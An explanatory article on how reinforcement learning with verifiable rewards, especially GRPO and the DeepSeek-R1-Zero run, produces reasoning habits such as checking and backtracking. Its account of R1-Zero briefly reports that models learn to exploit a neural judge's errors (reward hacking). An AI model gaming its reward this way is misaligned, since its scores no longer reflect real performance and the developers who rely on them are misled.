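# Reward Design, Model Size and the Reasoning Behaviours That Reinforcement Learning Produces in Language Models

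## How a reward for correct answers can change the way a model reasons

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first train the model on a very large collection of web pages, books and code. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model. A base model can continue almost any text, but it has not been trained to follow instructions. Given a mathematics problem, it may solve it, write another problem, or produce irrelevant text until it reaches the length limit.

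Language models solve hard problems more often when they write out intermediate steps before the answer. The model samples this text, called a chain of thought, token by token like any other text. Each token becomes part of the input for later tokens, so a sentence such as "let me check that" can change the rest of the solution.

In reinforcement learning, the model answers a question, something scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical weights of the network) so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In mathematics and programming, a short program can score the answer by comparing the final result with the known one or by running tests on the code. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An outcome reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, while a format reward adds or subtracts points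 for layout, such as putting the answer in a box.

Before reinforcement learning, laboratories usually trained the model to imitate worked solutions, a step called supervised fine-tuning. Zero RL skips this step and starts reinforcement learning directly from the base model, as defined in *SimpleRL-Zoo*, a study of ten base models (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025). The method became famous through DeepSeek-R1-Zero, whose solutions came to include reflection that nobody had demonstrated after pretraining.

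If a fine-tuned model checks its work, it may have learned the habit from the solutions it imitated. Zero RL rules out that explanation because it skips fine-tuning and applies RL directly to the pretrained base model. The habit could still come from pretraining, though. The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* reports that the base model's training data included a large volume of reasoning traces, and that some of the web pages in it contained answers written by OpenAI's models.

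In distillation, unlike in zero RL, one model learns by imitating solutions that another wrote. DeepSeek-AI, the company behind R1-Zero, fine-tuned six smaller models this way on 800,000 samples. A distilled model that checks its work has copied the habit, so its checking is not evidence of what a reward alone can produce in a model of that size.

Size is ambiguous for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many sub-networks but use only a few of them for each token. The base model of R1-Zero has 671 billion total parameters, but only 37 billion are active, meaning that they process a given token. In a dense model, all parameters are active, so the two counts are the same.

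### The behaviours that researchers count

A reasoning behaviour is a recognisable kind of step in a written solution. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, identified four that depart from linear calculation: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting and backward chaining. Zeng and colleagues kept the first three but replaced backward chaining, which was of little relevance to their mathematics problems, with enumeration. The examples below follow Zeng and colleagues' list and all use a puzzle from Gandhi and colleagues, in which the goal is to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 using arithmetic.

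Verification means checking an intermediate result or a final answer within the solution.

> (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 = 8 × 4 = 32.  
> Check: 32 is the target, and each of the four numbers appears once.

Backtracking means explicitly giving up one approach and starting another.

> 30 + 3 + 4 − 25 = 12, which is far too low.  
> Adding and subtracting will not reach the target, so I will try multiplying by 4.

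Subgoal setting means naming an intermediate target before working on it.

> First I will turn 30 and 25 into one small number, and only then use 3 and 4.  
> 30 − 25 = 5.

Enumeration means going through the possible cases.

> With 5, 3 and 4 I can try 5 × 3 + 4 = 19, 5 × 4 + 3 = 23, (3 + 4) × 5 = 35 and (5 + 3) × 4 = 32. Only the last one fits.

Backward chaining would have begun at the other end: 32 is 8 × 4, so 30, 25 and 3 have to make 8.

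These behaviours overlap more than their definitions suggest. The backtracking example, for instance, contains a small check ("far too low") before the change of course. The labelling rules in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) count only the checking step as verification and the pivot after a failure as backtracking. Other studies leave the decision to the labeller, which is normally another language model. Gandhi and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini and report how often a behaviour occurs on average. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-4o and report the share of answers that contain the behaviour at all, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Zeng and colleagues also told GPT-4o to look actively for beneficial behaviours, which may well inflate all their counts. A change between the start and end of one training run is more reliable than any single level.

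### From rewards to advantages

Most of the experiments on zero RL use one algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For each question *q*, the current model samples a group of *G* complete answers, or rollouts, *o*₁ to *o*_G. The checker gives them rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. GRPO then converts each reward into an advantage, which measures how much better or worse the rollout scored than its group, in units of the group's standard deviation:

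$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The training algorithm adjusts the parameters θ to increase this objective:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\Big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

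Here π_θ(*o*|*q*) is the probability that the model gives answer *o* to question *q*, and π_old is the model that sampled the group. The ratio ρ measures how much the answer's probability has changed since sampling. Multiplying it by the advantage rewards the model for making good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. The clip removes the incentive to push an answer's probability further once it has moved by more than a fraction ε. The last term, the KL penalty, discourages the model from drifting far from a reference model, with β setting the penalty's strength. The model still drifts a long way over thousands of steps, so DeepSeek-AI periodically replaced the reference with the latest version of the model. Implementations also differ in whether every answer or every token counts equally in the sum, which affects how long answers become.

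An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network to predict the final reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek-AI dropped that network because a model may later revise or contradict what it wrote early in a long solution, which makes a partial answer a poor guide to the final one. GRPO avoids the prediction by comparing only finished answers.

Take a group of 16 rollouts in which one is correct, with a reward of 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. The mean is 1/16, or 0.0625. The standard deviation is √15/16, about 0.242. The correct rollout gets (1 − 0.0625)/0.242, about +3.87, and each wrong one gets −0.0625/0.242, about −0.26. The fifteen small negatives cancel the one large positive. (Software that divides by *G* − 1 when it computes the standard deviation gives +3.75 and −0.25.) For right-or-wrong rewards the general rule is short. With *n*⁺ correct and *n*⁻ wrong rollouts,

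$$A^{+}=\sqrt{n^{-}/n^{+}},\qquad A^{-}=-\sqrt{n^{+}/n^{-}}$$

so in an evenly split group every rollout gets plus or minus 1, and a rare success counts nearly four times as much as it would there.

Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. If the only correct solution in a group includes a sentence that checks the work, training makes that sentence more likely along with the rest of the solution, whether or not the check helped. Over many groups, the effects on sentences that appear in correct solutions by coincidence average out. Checking becomes more common if it appears more often in correct solutions than in wrong ones, even if no one asks for it.

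Averaging out can fail, though. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, point out that a lucky guess earns the same +3.87 as a real solution. With four-option questions, blind guessing produces an average of four correct rollouts in a group of 16. Guessing is less likely to succeed on open mathematics problems, but about a quarter of the roughly 7,400 training problems they analysed have an integer between −10 and 10 as the answer. On those problems, a model that picked at random from the 21 possible numbers would get at least one correct answer in 54% of its groups. When Wang and colleagues gave every correct rollout the same weight, a 0.5-billion-parameter model's average score on eight tests rose from 34.2 under GRPO to 36.6. It gained most on tests with few possible answers and lost three points on MATH-500, which has open-ended answers. This pattern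 fits their account of guessing, which also means that a habit can spread in a weak model because it happened to precede correct guesses.

### Why the success rate matters

If all rollouts in a group are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The same happens if all are right. Such a group contributes nothing to the update apart from the KL penalty. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, make this exact. With *k* correct rollouts out of *G*, the update from one question is

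$$g=\sigma\,(\bar{s}_{+}-\bar{s}_{-}),\qquad \sigma=\frac{\sqrt{k(G-k)}}{G}$$

where the bracket is the average direction that favours the correct rollouts minus the average direction that favours the wrong ones. The multiplier σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. It is 0.5 for eight correct out of 16 and 0.24 for one out of 16. A lone success thus carries a very large weight as a single rollout, yet its group as a whole moves the model about half as strongly as an evenly split one.

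Suppose each of the *G* rollouts in a group is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others. All are correct with probability *p*^G and all are wrong with probability (1 − *p*)^G, so the probability of the informative case, a group with both right and wrong answers, is 1 − *p*^G − (1 − *p*)^G.

| Success rate on the question | Informative groups, 8 rollouts | Informative groups, 16 rollouts | Informative groups, 64 rollouts |
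|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 97.2% | over 99.9% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 56.0% | 96.2% |
| 1% | 7.7% | 14.9% | 47.4% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 6.2% |

The number of groups that carry a signal falls steeply as the success rate approaches zero. DeepSeek-AI trained a 32-billion-parameter model with 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question. At a success rate of 20%, about 31 of the 32 groups would carry a signal. At 1%, about five would, and at 0.1%, about one group every two steps would. Two models that train on the same questions with the same reward can therefore receive very different amounts of signal because one solves the questions more often.

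Real collections of problems mix easy and hard ones. On Big-Math, a set of 215,608 problems with measured solve rates, Bay and Yearick calculate that 44% of groups of eight would be uninformative. Several methods try to reduce this waste. *DAPO* (2025) samples extra questions and discards those on which all answers are right or all are wrong. *DRIFT* (2026) reserves full-strength GRPO updates for questions with success rates between 20% and 80%, where at least 83.2% of groups are informative. *Where Groups Split* (2026) describes how to predict which questions will give mixed groups before generating rollouts for them. These methods direct computation towards questions the model can sometimes solve, but the model still learns nothing from questions it never solves.

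When every answer in a group is wrong, a format reward can still give some answers a higher reward than others. If eight of 16 wrong answers use the required layout and earn a point for it, GRPO gives those eight an advantage of +1 and the others −1, so the model receives a strong training signal that is entirely about layout.

Pass@k, a common measure of ability, is the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. For a question with a success rate of 1%, pass@16 is 15%, almost the same as the share of informative groups, because a group almost never has 16 correct answers. On hard questions, the base model's pass@k is therefore roughly the share of groups that GRPO can learn from. Pass@k also helps show what training changed. If accuracy on a single try rises but pass@k at large *k* does not, training has mostly made the model more reliable at giving answers it could already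 find. If pass@k rises too, the model now solves problems within *k* tries that it previously could not.

### How an unrequested behaviour spreads

The following model is an illustration, and its numbers come from no experiment. Let *f* be the share of a model's answers that contain a check. Track the log-odds of checking, ln(*f*/(1 − *f*)), which is zero at 50% and has no ceiling or floor. At each update, let the log-odds change in proportion to the benefit of checking:

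$$\ln\frac{f_{t+1}}{1-f_{t+1}}=\ln\frac{f_t}{1-f_t}+0.5\,\big(s_{\text{with}}-s_{\text{without}}\big)$$

where *s* is the success rate of answers with and without a check. If checking adds 10 percentage points, the log-odds grow by 0.05 per update. If it costs 5 points, they shrink by 0.025.

| Share of answers with a check at the start | Effect of checking on success | After 100 updates | After 200 updates |
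|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | +10 points | 89% | 99.9% |
| 0.05% | +10 points | 7% | 92% |
| 5% | −5 points | 0.4% | 0.04% |

None of these rows includes a direct reward for checking. Checking becomes nearly universal in the first row because it increases the model's expected reward, and it disappears in the third because it does not. In the middle row, checking increases the expected reward as much as in the first, but it is rarer and lags the first row by about 93 updates. A researcher who stopped after 100 updates would find it in one answer out of fourteen and might conclude that the reward had failed to produce it.

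Log-odds are a natural scale for measuring changes in how often a behaviour appears. *Asymmetric Prompt Weighting for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) derives, for an idealised update, that learning adds increments to the log-odds of the success rate. However, the derivation does not cover the frequency of a behaviour.

The illustration almost certainly overstates how fast rare behaviours grow. It assumes that the log-odds of checking grow by the same step however rarely the model checks, but a real update uses only sampled answers. At 0.05%, one answer in 2,000 contains a check, so with 512 rollouts per step a single example appears about every fourth step, and it may land in an uninformative group. *Amortized Reasoning Tree Search* (2026) treats this gap between possible and sampled answers as a systematic bias against rare lines of reasoning. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning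 Capability Boundary* (2025) sets out the standard update for one sampled token. For a single choice between checking and not checking, this update implies an average step in log-odds proportional to *f*(1 − *f*), so early growth from 0.05% is about 95 times slower than from 5%. According to the same paper, prolonged training can still shift probability towards rare but well-rewarded tokens once the common options have settled.

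Experiments support the idea that reinforcement learning selects among a model's existing reasoning habits. Chen, Li and Zou (2025), in *On the Mechanism of Reasoning Pattern Selection in Reinforcement Learning*, sorted models' solutions to number puzzles, long sums and difficult mathematics problems into patterns, such as verifying after each step or only at the end. After reinforcement learning, the models relied more on the patterns with higher success rates, while the success rate of a given pattern often stayed about the same. In their mathematical analysis, models that reason well at the start converge quickly, while weak ones progress slowly. The models in the experiments had first been fine-tuned briefly to set the answer format, so the result is close to zero RL but not an instance of it.

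Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, had tighter control over what the model knew beforehand. They gave an instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters arithmetic problems on eleven scrambled symbols, so that habits from ordinary mathematics would be of little use. The model had to find either the result of a series of operations from the starting value, or the starting value from the result. The researchers fine-tuned one set of models to work forwards through the operations, another to work backwards, and a third to use either method at random. All three sets solved about 80% of short problems. The researchers then trained them on longer problems, using GRPO with an outcome reward. The forward-only models stalled at about 60% accuracy and the backward-only models at about 50%. The models that had both methods climbed above 95%, chiefly because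 they learned to use the suitable method for each kind of problem.

No new method appeared in any of the runs, which is consistent with Gandhi and colleagues' claim that reinforcement learning can only amplify behaviours that already occur in successful answers. One small model on an artificial task cannot establish that this is true in general. The base models used in zero RL were trained on far more varied reasoning than the two methods here, and a behaviour that seems absent from a few hundred samples may still occur once in 10,000.

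Krishnamurthy and colleagues also changed the training problems so that 75% or 90% suited forward reasoning, and the share of forward solutions settled at about the same percentage. Behaviour counts therefore need careful interpretation, because a behaviour can become more common when the questions call for it more often, with no change in the reward or the model.

### Reward, size and pretraining as candidate causes

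The illustration has only a few parts, and the rival explanations of emergent reasoning concern different ones. The reward determines which behaviours are reinforced. With a pure outcome reward, checking is reinforced if it leads to more correct answers. A penalty for long answers would lower the reward for the same check, and a bonus for checking would raise it even where the check is useless.

Model size may determine whether checking helps, because checking only helps a model that can recognise its own mistakes. A model that cannot will confirm its errors or abandon correct answers, and the extra text may push it past the length limit before it gives any answer. Size also affects the success rate, and therefore the number of informative groups.

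Pretraining sets the starting frequency of each behaviour, and the table shows how much can depend on it. The effects of size and pretraining are hard to separate here, because a larger model may show a behaviour more often even when trained on similar text. Gandhi and colleagues found that, before any reinforcement learning, Llama-3.1-70B showed their four behaviours more often than Llama-3.2-3B, but backtracking was limited even in the larger model.

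Researchers cannot separate these causes by counting how often a habit appears at the end of training. In the illustration, 7% of answers contain a check after 100 updates whether the habit started at 0.05% and adds 10 points or started at 5% and adds 0.7 points. To separate the causes, researchers have to measure the starting frequency and the benefit separately, or change one cause while holding the others fixed.

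The same care applies to scale invariance, the claim that one training recipe has the same effect on models of every size, because "effect" can mean a change in accuracy or in behaviour. A small model may well become more accurate at mathematics without coming to check and backtrack as large ones do, for example by finishing its answers properly or splitting problems into steps. Zeng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models at five sizes, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with an outcome reward, and accuracy rose in every one. However, the two smallest models mainly took up subgoal setting, while the 7- and 32-billion-parameter models, which already showed strong reasoning behaviours at the start, hardly changed in behaviour.

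## DeepSeek-R1-Zero: one reward at 671 billion parameters and below

Much of the argument about emergent reasoning goes back to the training run that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI described the run in *DeepSeek-R1* in January 2025 and again that September in a *Nature* paper, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The *Nature* version has a long supplement, and some of the added details weaken the earlier claims.

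DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero by zero RL, using GRPO on DeepSeek-V3-Base (671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active). The accuracy reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Answers that put their reasoning between two tags earned a format reward, which had the same weight. DeepSeek-AI did not use a neural network as the judge because it had found that a model learns to exploit the judge's errors during long training (reward hacking).

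If the format reward is also 0 or 1, then at first a correct answer without the tags earns as much as a wrong answer with them. Once all 16 rollouts for a question use the tags, the format reward adds one point to every score. GRPO removes that point when it subtracts the group's mean, so the scores differ only by correctness. For most of the run, R1-Zero therefore probably trained on a reward very close to a pure outcome reward. That reward did not always measure reasoning, because DeepSeek-AI's pool of reasoning questions included 22,000 multiple-choice science questions with four to eight options, on which lucky guesses are common.

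A short template before each question describes an assistant that thinks the problem through and then answers, and it specifies the tags. DeepSeek-AI deliberately left out any instruction to reflect or follow a particular strategy so that it could observe what developed. The model's chain of thought is unsurprising, since the template asks for reasoning before the answer. Checking and backtracking are more interesting because the template mentions neither.

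The model wrote about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 training steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. Training took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs, and DeepSeek-AI puts the cost at $202,000, not counting pretraining.

R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, a demanding mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0% in the January paper, and the *Nature* article gives the final figure as 77.9%. Both versions report identical scores on three other tests (MATH-500, LiveCodeBench and Codeforces), so the higher figure may come from a new measurement rather than more training. On the hardest of the five levels in the MATH collection, accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%. However, R1-Zero scored lower than the base model (46.6 against 58.6) on IFEval, which tests whether a model obeys explicit instructions such as a limit on the number of sentences.

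### Longer answers and the "aha moment"

During training, R1-Zero's answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. In January, DeepSeek-AI wrote that this growth did not result from external adjustments. According to the methods section in *Nature*, however, DeepSeek-AI doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200, and both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The higher limit explains part of what happened in the last fifth of the run. It cannot explain the earlier growth, for which the reward is a good candidate.

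The best-known product of the run is a single solution by an intermediate version of the model. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of

$$\sqrt{a-\sqrt{a+x}}=x,\qquad a>1.$$

The model squares both sides twice and reaches

$$x^4-2ax^2-x+(a^2-a)=0.$$

The model then writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here", followed by a plan to re-evaluate the work step by step, and starts again from the original equation. The excerpt ends as the model is about to square both sides for the second time. DeepSeek-AI presented the passage as a sign that a model with the right incentives develops advanced strategies on its own, and called it an aha moment for the researchers too.

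The passage is a weak example of self-correction because the model's work was already correct when it stopped to repeat it. The equation factors into (*x*² + *x* + 1 − *a*)(*x*² − *x* − *a*) = 0, and the only root that satisfies the original problem is *x* = (√(4*a* − 3) − 1)/2. The excerpt ends before showing whether the second attempt went any better. The passage does show the model rechecking a result without being instructed to, which counts as verification even though the result was correct.

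The two versions also use the phrase "aha moment" differently. The January version uses it for the phase in which the model learned to reconsider its first approach, and illustrates it with this one solution. The *Nature* version uses it for a sudden increase in the use of the word "wait".

The evidence for that increase is in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. Three experts each listed words that signal reflection, then merged their lists into ten: wait, mistake, however, but, retry, error, verify, wrong, evaluate and check. The count of these words rose gradually over the run to five to seven times its starting level. By contrast, "wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

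These figures are word counts, and the answers were getting longer. An answer five times as long in the same style would contain about five times as many reflective words, so the rise doesn't show that R1-Zero reflected more often per page of reasoning. Several words on the list also have ordinary uses in mathematics. The model can write "evaluate the integral" or "but" without reconsidering anything.

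The spikes also begin at about the point where DeepSeek-AI doubled the length limit, and a model with more room may simply start over more often. But "wait" was already appearing thousands of steps earlier, and a rare habit that raises the reward would also stay near zero for a long time before it spread quickly. The published counts are not enough to distinguish these explanations. Such training does not always produce a sudden change. *Logic-RL* (2025) reports that words like "check" and "verify" increased steadily over 1,800 steps in a smaller model.

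### What the base model had already read

R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, already showed some reflection before reinforcement learning. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested the base model on 500 MATH problems using R1-Zero's template, and some of its answers contained "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero reflected more often on the same problems, but answers with reflection were not necessarily more accurate. The base model's use of "wait" is consistent with DeepSeek-AI's finding that the word was nearly absent early in training, since a rare word can still appear in a sample of 500 answers.

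The base model could have learned such habits from its 14.8 trillion training tokens, which included the reasoning traces and OpenAI-written answers mentioned earlier. According to the supplement, all the text came from ordinary web pages and e-books, and DeepSeek-AI did not deliberately add synthetic text. The data end in July 2024, two months before OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model according to the supplement. The OpenAI answers must therefore have come from earlier models. V3-Base could have learned from them how to lay out a solution, and perhaps how to check one, but they were not transcripts of a model trained the way R1-Zero was.

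DeepSeek-AI's supplement gives pretraining a large role, explaining that exposure to reasoning lets the base model generate plausible candidate solutions, which reinforcement learning then sorts through, strengthening the good ones. This describes selection, which fits poorly with the *Nature* article's term "self-evolution". In Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*, Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist who reviewed the *Nature* article, also stresses that DeepSeek needed a decent guesser to begin with. V3-Base met that requirement, averaging 15.6% on AIME. If it solved a question at that rate, a group of 16 answers would include both right and wrong ones in 93% of cases. Real questions vary around that average, and some would have given no signal.

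Kambhampati also doubts that the visible text reveals how the model reaches its answers, since the outcome reward does not single out the useful steps. None of this casts doubt on the gain in accuracy. Gibney (2025), in *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, quotes an outside researcher who considers it fairly clear that pure reinforcement learning can produce very high performance. The disagreement is about where the reasoning behaviours came from, and there is growing evidence that they existed before reinforcement learning. *Inherited, Not Invented* (2026), which traces the word "wait" through different stages of training, cites several studies that found reflection or self-correction in base models.

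### A reward for keeping to one language

R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one solution. DeepSeek-AI thinks the habit may come from the pretraining text, most of which was in those two languages. An outcome reward does nothing to stop it, because a correct answer earns the same in any mixture. For DeepSeek-R1, the more readable successor that it built for users, the company therefore added a language-consistency reward:

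$$r_{\text{language}}=\frac{\text{number of words in the target language}}{\text{number of words in the chain of thought}}$$

DeepSeek-AI tested the extra reward on a distilled model with 7 billion parameters, not on R1-Zero itself. Without the reward, the model increasingly mixed languages during training, whereas its language consistency remained stable when the reward was included. The reward left accuracy in mathematics about the same and slightly lowered accuracy in programming. DeepSeek-AI accepted this drop because people prefer text they can read.

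This small experiment is better evidence about reward design than anything in the R1-Zero run, because both versions started from the same model and only the reward differed. It shows that a reward can change how the reasoning looks while barely changing mathematical accuracy.

GRPO can also magnify small differences in such a reward. If all 16 answers in a group are wrong, and eight are entirely in English while the other eight have 2% of their words in Chinese, the language rewards are 1.00 and 0.98, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The advantages are therefore +1 and −1, the same as in a group split evenly between right and wrong answers, so a difference that a reader would hardly notice pushes the model as hard as a difference in correctness would. In groups with both right and wrong answers, the language reward is only a small correction. It has its strongest effect on questions that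 the model always or never solves.

### The same training on smaller models

Before training its 671-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-AI tried reinforcement learning on two much smaller base models, a dense one with 7 billion parameters and a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME. Their answers tended to become repetitive as they grew longer, and the extra reasoning did not make them more accurate. The company saw substantial gains when it moved to a dense model with 32 billion parameters and to mixture-of-experts models with 230 and 671 billion. It concluded that reinforcement learning from a base model depends heavily on the model's capacity, and advised other researchers to use sufficiently large models when testing the method.

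The supplement describes these failures in one paragraph, which gives no scores and doesn't name the 7-billion-parameter model. AIME is also very hard for small models. A model that went from solving 1% of the problems to 3% would have tripled its success rate but would still look like a failure. Zeng and colleagues, who also used easier tests, found that accuracy rose at every size down to half a billion parameters.

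In its supplement, DeepSeek-AI reports a success at 7 billion parameters. It trained Qwen2-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba's Qwen series, for about 10,000 updates. It chose this model because it was released in August 2024, before o1, and so could not have learned from the output of reasoning models. After training, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024 and 18.1% on AIME 2025, while Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 7.9% and 4.6%. DeepSeek-AI concludes that the model developed advanced reasoning strategies by itself, but the published figures are only accuracy scores, which don't measure reasoning strategies. They do show that 7 billion parameters are sometimes enough for this kind of training to help. The model that failed may have had less mathematics in its pretraining, or DeepSeek-AI may have trained it differently.

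The most informative comparison uses Qwen2.5-32B. DeepSeek-AI trained one copy of this base model with zero RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, programming and science questions, using nearly the same settings as for R1-Zero. It distilled DeepSeek-R1 into another copy, which received no RL. The table also includes R1-Zero for reference. GPQA Diamond contains graduate-level science questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

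| Base model | Training | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Zero RL | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Distillation from R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | Zero RL (R1-Zero) | 77.9 | 95.9 | 75.8 | 50.0 |

Reinforcement learning brought the 32-billion-parameter model level with QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from the Qwen team that scores 50.0 on AIME. Distillation raised the model's score 25.6 points higher than reinforcement learning did. DeepSeek-AI concluded that distillation into a small model works very well, while large-scale reinforcement learning on that model requires far more computation and may still perform worse.

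Both copies have the same architecture and number of parameters, so size cannot explain why one of them stopped at 47%. A 32-billion-parameter model can evidently solve about 73% of AIME problems with the right weights, but its own reinforcement learning did not produce them. The distilled Qwen model with 7 billion parameters scores 55.5% on AIME, and even the one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9%, more than Qwen2-Math-7B reached through reinforcement learning. Models this small can use long solutions productively if they have examples to learn from. The repetition that DeepSeek-AI saw in its first experiments was therefore a failure of that training on those models, and does not prove that small models lack the capacity for long reasoning.

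Distillation transfers behaviours as well as performance. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) compares the distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model with a pretrained Qwen2.5 model of the same size on MATH problems and finds reflection in both, but far more often in the distilled model. Some of this difference may come from pretraining, because the paper names Qwen2.5-1.5B as the distilled model's starting point, while DeepSeek-AI lists Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) likewise uses distilled models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters as examples of models that keep some of R1's characteristics.

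Imitation can teach behaviours that reinforcement learning misses because it does not depend on what the model samples. Fine-tuning on an example of successfully changing approach raises the probability of that example, however unlikely the model was to write it.

### What the comparison leaves open

The distillation result is harder to interpret because the teacher was R1, not R1-Zero. Before R1's reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-AI fine-tuned it on thousands of solutions chosen partly because they included reflection and verification. Human annotators had rewritten some of them in a conversational style, and a language model then rewrote more in the same way. DeepSeek-AI says in the supplement that R1's vivid reasoning style mainly reflects DeepSeek-AI's own engineering. The small models therefore copied a mixture of habits that reinforcement learning had found and habits that people had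 selected. Their training set also included about 395,000 mathematics samples averaging some 6,100 tokens, and part of the gain may come from the methods in those solutions rather than from habits such as checking.

The table also contains only accuracy scores, which don't show how the reasoning of the two Qwen models differed. The model trained by reinforcement learning may have checked and backtracked as often as the distilled one, but less effectively. There is no score for Qwen2.5-32B before training, so the size of the improvement from reinforcement learning is unknown.

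Model size may not explain the gap between R1-Zero's 77.9% and Qwen2.5-32B's 47.0%, because the two runs differ in other ways. R1-Zero could write answers of up to 65,536 tokens in its last 2,200 steps, while the limit for the Qwen model stayed at 32,768. Different companies also pretrained the two base models on different text. V3-Base has 21 times as many total parameters as Qwen2.5-32B, but only slightly more active parameters (37 billion against 32 billion). If size does explain the gap, the reason must be how much the network can store rather than how many parameters it uses on each token.

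Even among the distilled models, size does not reliably predict performance. The Llama model with 70 billion parameters scores 70.0% on AIME and the Qwen model with 14 billion scores 69.7%, although both learned from the same samples. Qwen's pretraining made up for a fivefold difference in parameters on this test.

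## Early copies of R1-Zero from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters

Within days of R1-Zero's release, several research groups tried its recipe on open models of 1 to 7 billion parameters and reported aha moments. None of the models was larger than the 7-billion-parameter one on which DeepSeek-AI's first attempt had failed, so the copies test whether the recipe needs a large model. The runs also take little enough compute that other researchers can repeat them and examine how the base models behaved before reinforcement learning.

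### Countdown at half a billion parameters and above

One of the first copies, *TinyZero* by Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), cost less than $30 to run. Its main task was Countdown, the number puzzle that supplied the examples of reasoning behaviours earlier. The model receives three or four numbers and a target, and it has to reach the target by using each number exactly once with +, −, × and ÷. For example, it might have to make 65 from 19, 36, 55 and 7:

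> 55 + 36 − 19 + 7 = 79 (not 65)  
> 55 + 36 + 19 − 7 = 103 (not 65)  
> 55 + 36 − 19 − 7 = 65 (this works)

These three attempts are made up, but *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (2025) describes a real model that uses the same format. After R1-Zero-style training on Countdown, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters lists its attempts and labels each one, which are the simplest forms of enumeration and verification. *TinyZero*'s reward had no term for either behaviour. It gave 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 for anything else, according to *Small Generalizable Prompt Predictive Models Can Steer Efficient RL Post-Training* (2026).

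Pan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 base models. According to their project page, the smallest, with 0.5 billion parameters, "fails to learn reasoning", while models with 3 billion or more develop sophisticated reasoning skills, including search and self-verification. The page gives no separate result for 1.5 billion parameters. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) reports that, with an outcome reward on Countdown, a 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 57.7% accuracy, slightly more than a 3-billion-parameter one (53.5%). The larger model improved at first and then got worse, possibly because of numerical differences between the software that samples answers and the software that trains on them.

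*Understanding and Mitigating Premature Confidence for Better LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an example of a failure on this puzzle. The model had to make 406 from 261, 278, 194 and 229. It wrote 261 + 278 − 229 + 194 = 406, although the left side is 504. It accepted this sum as correct and stopped reasoning, so it didn't find the solution, which only required swapping the signs of 278 and 229 (261 − 278 + 229 + 194 = 406).

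### SimpleRL: 8,000 problems and a 7-billion-parameter model

In the first SimpleRL report, which preceded SimpleRL-Zoo, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra pretraining in mathematics. They used PPO instead of GRPO, and about 8,000 problems from the MATH collection without worked solutions. The average score on five mathematics tests rose from 30.2 to 48.8. The AIME 2024 score rose from 16.7% (five of 30 problems) to 33.3% (ten problems). Supervised fine-tuning on the same 8,000 problems lowered the average to 26.5, so the problems alone cannot explain the gain.

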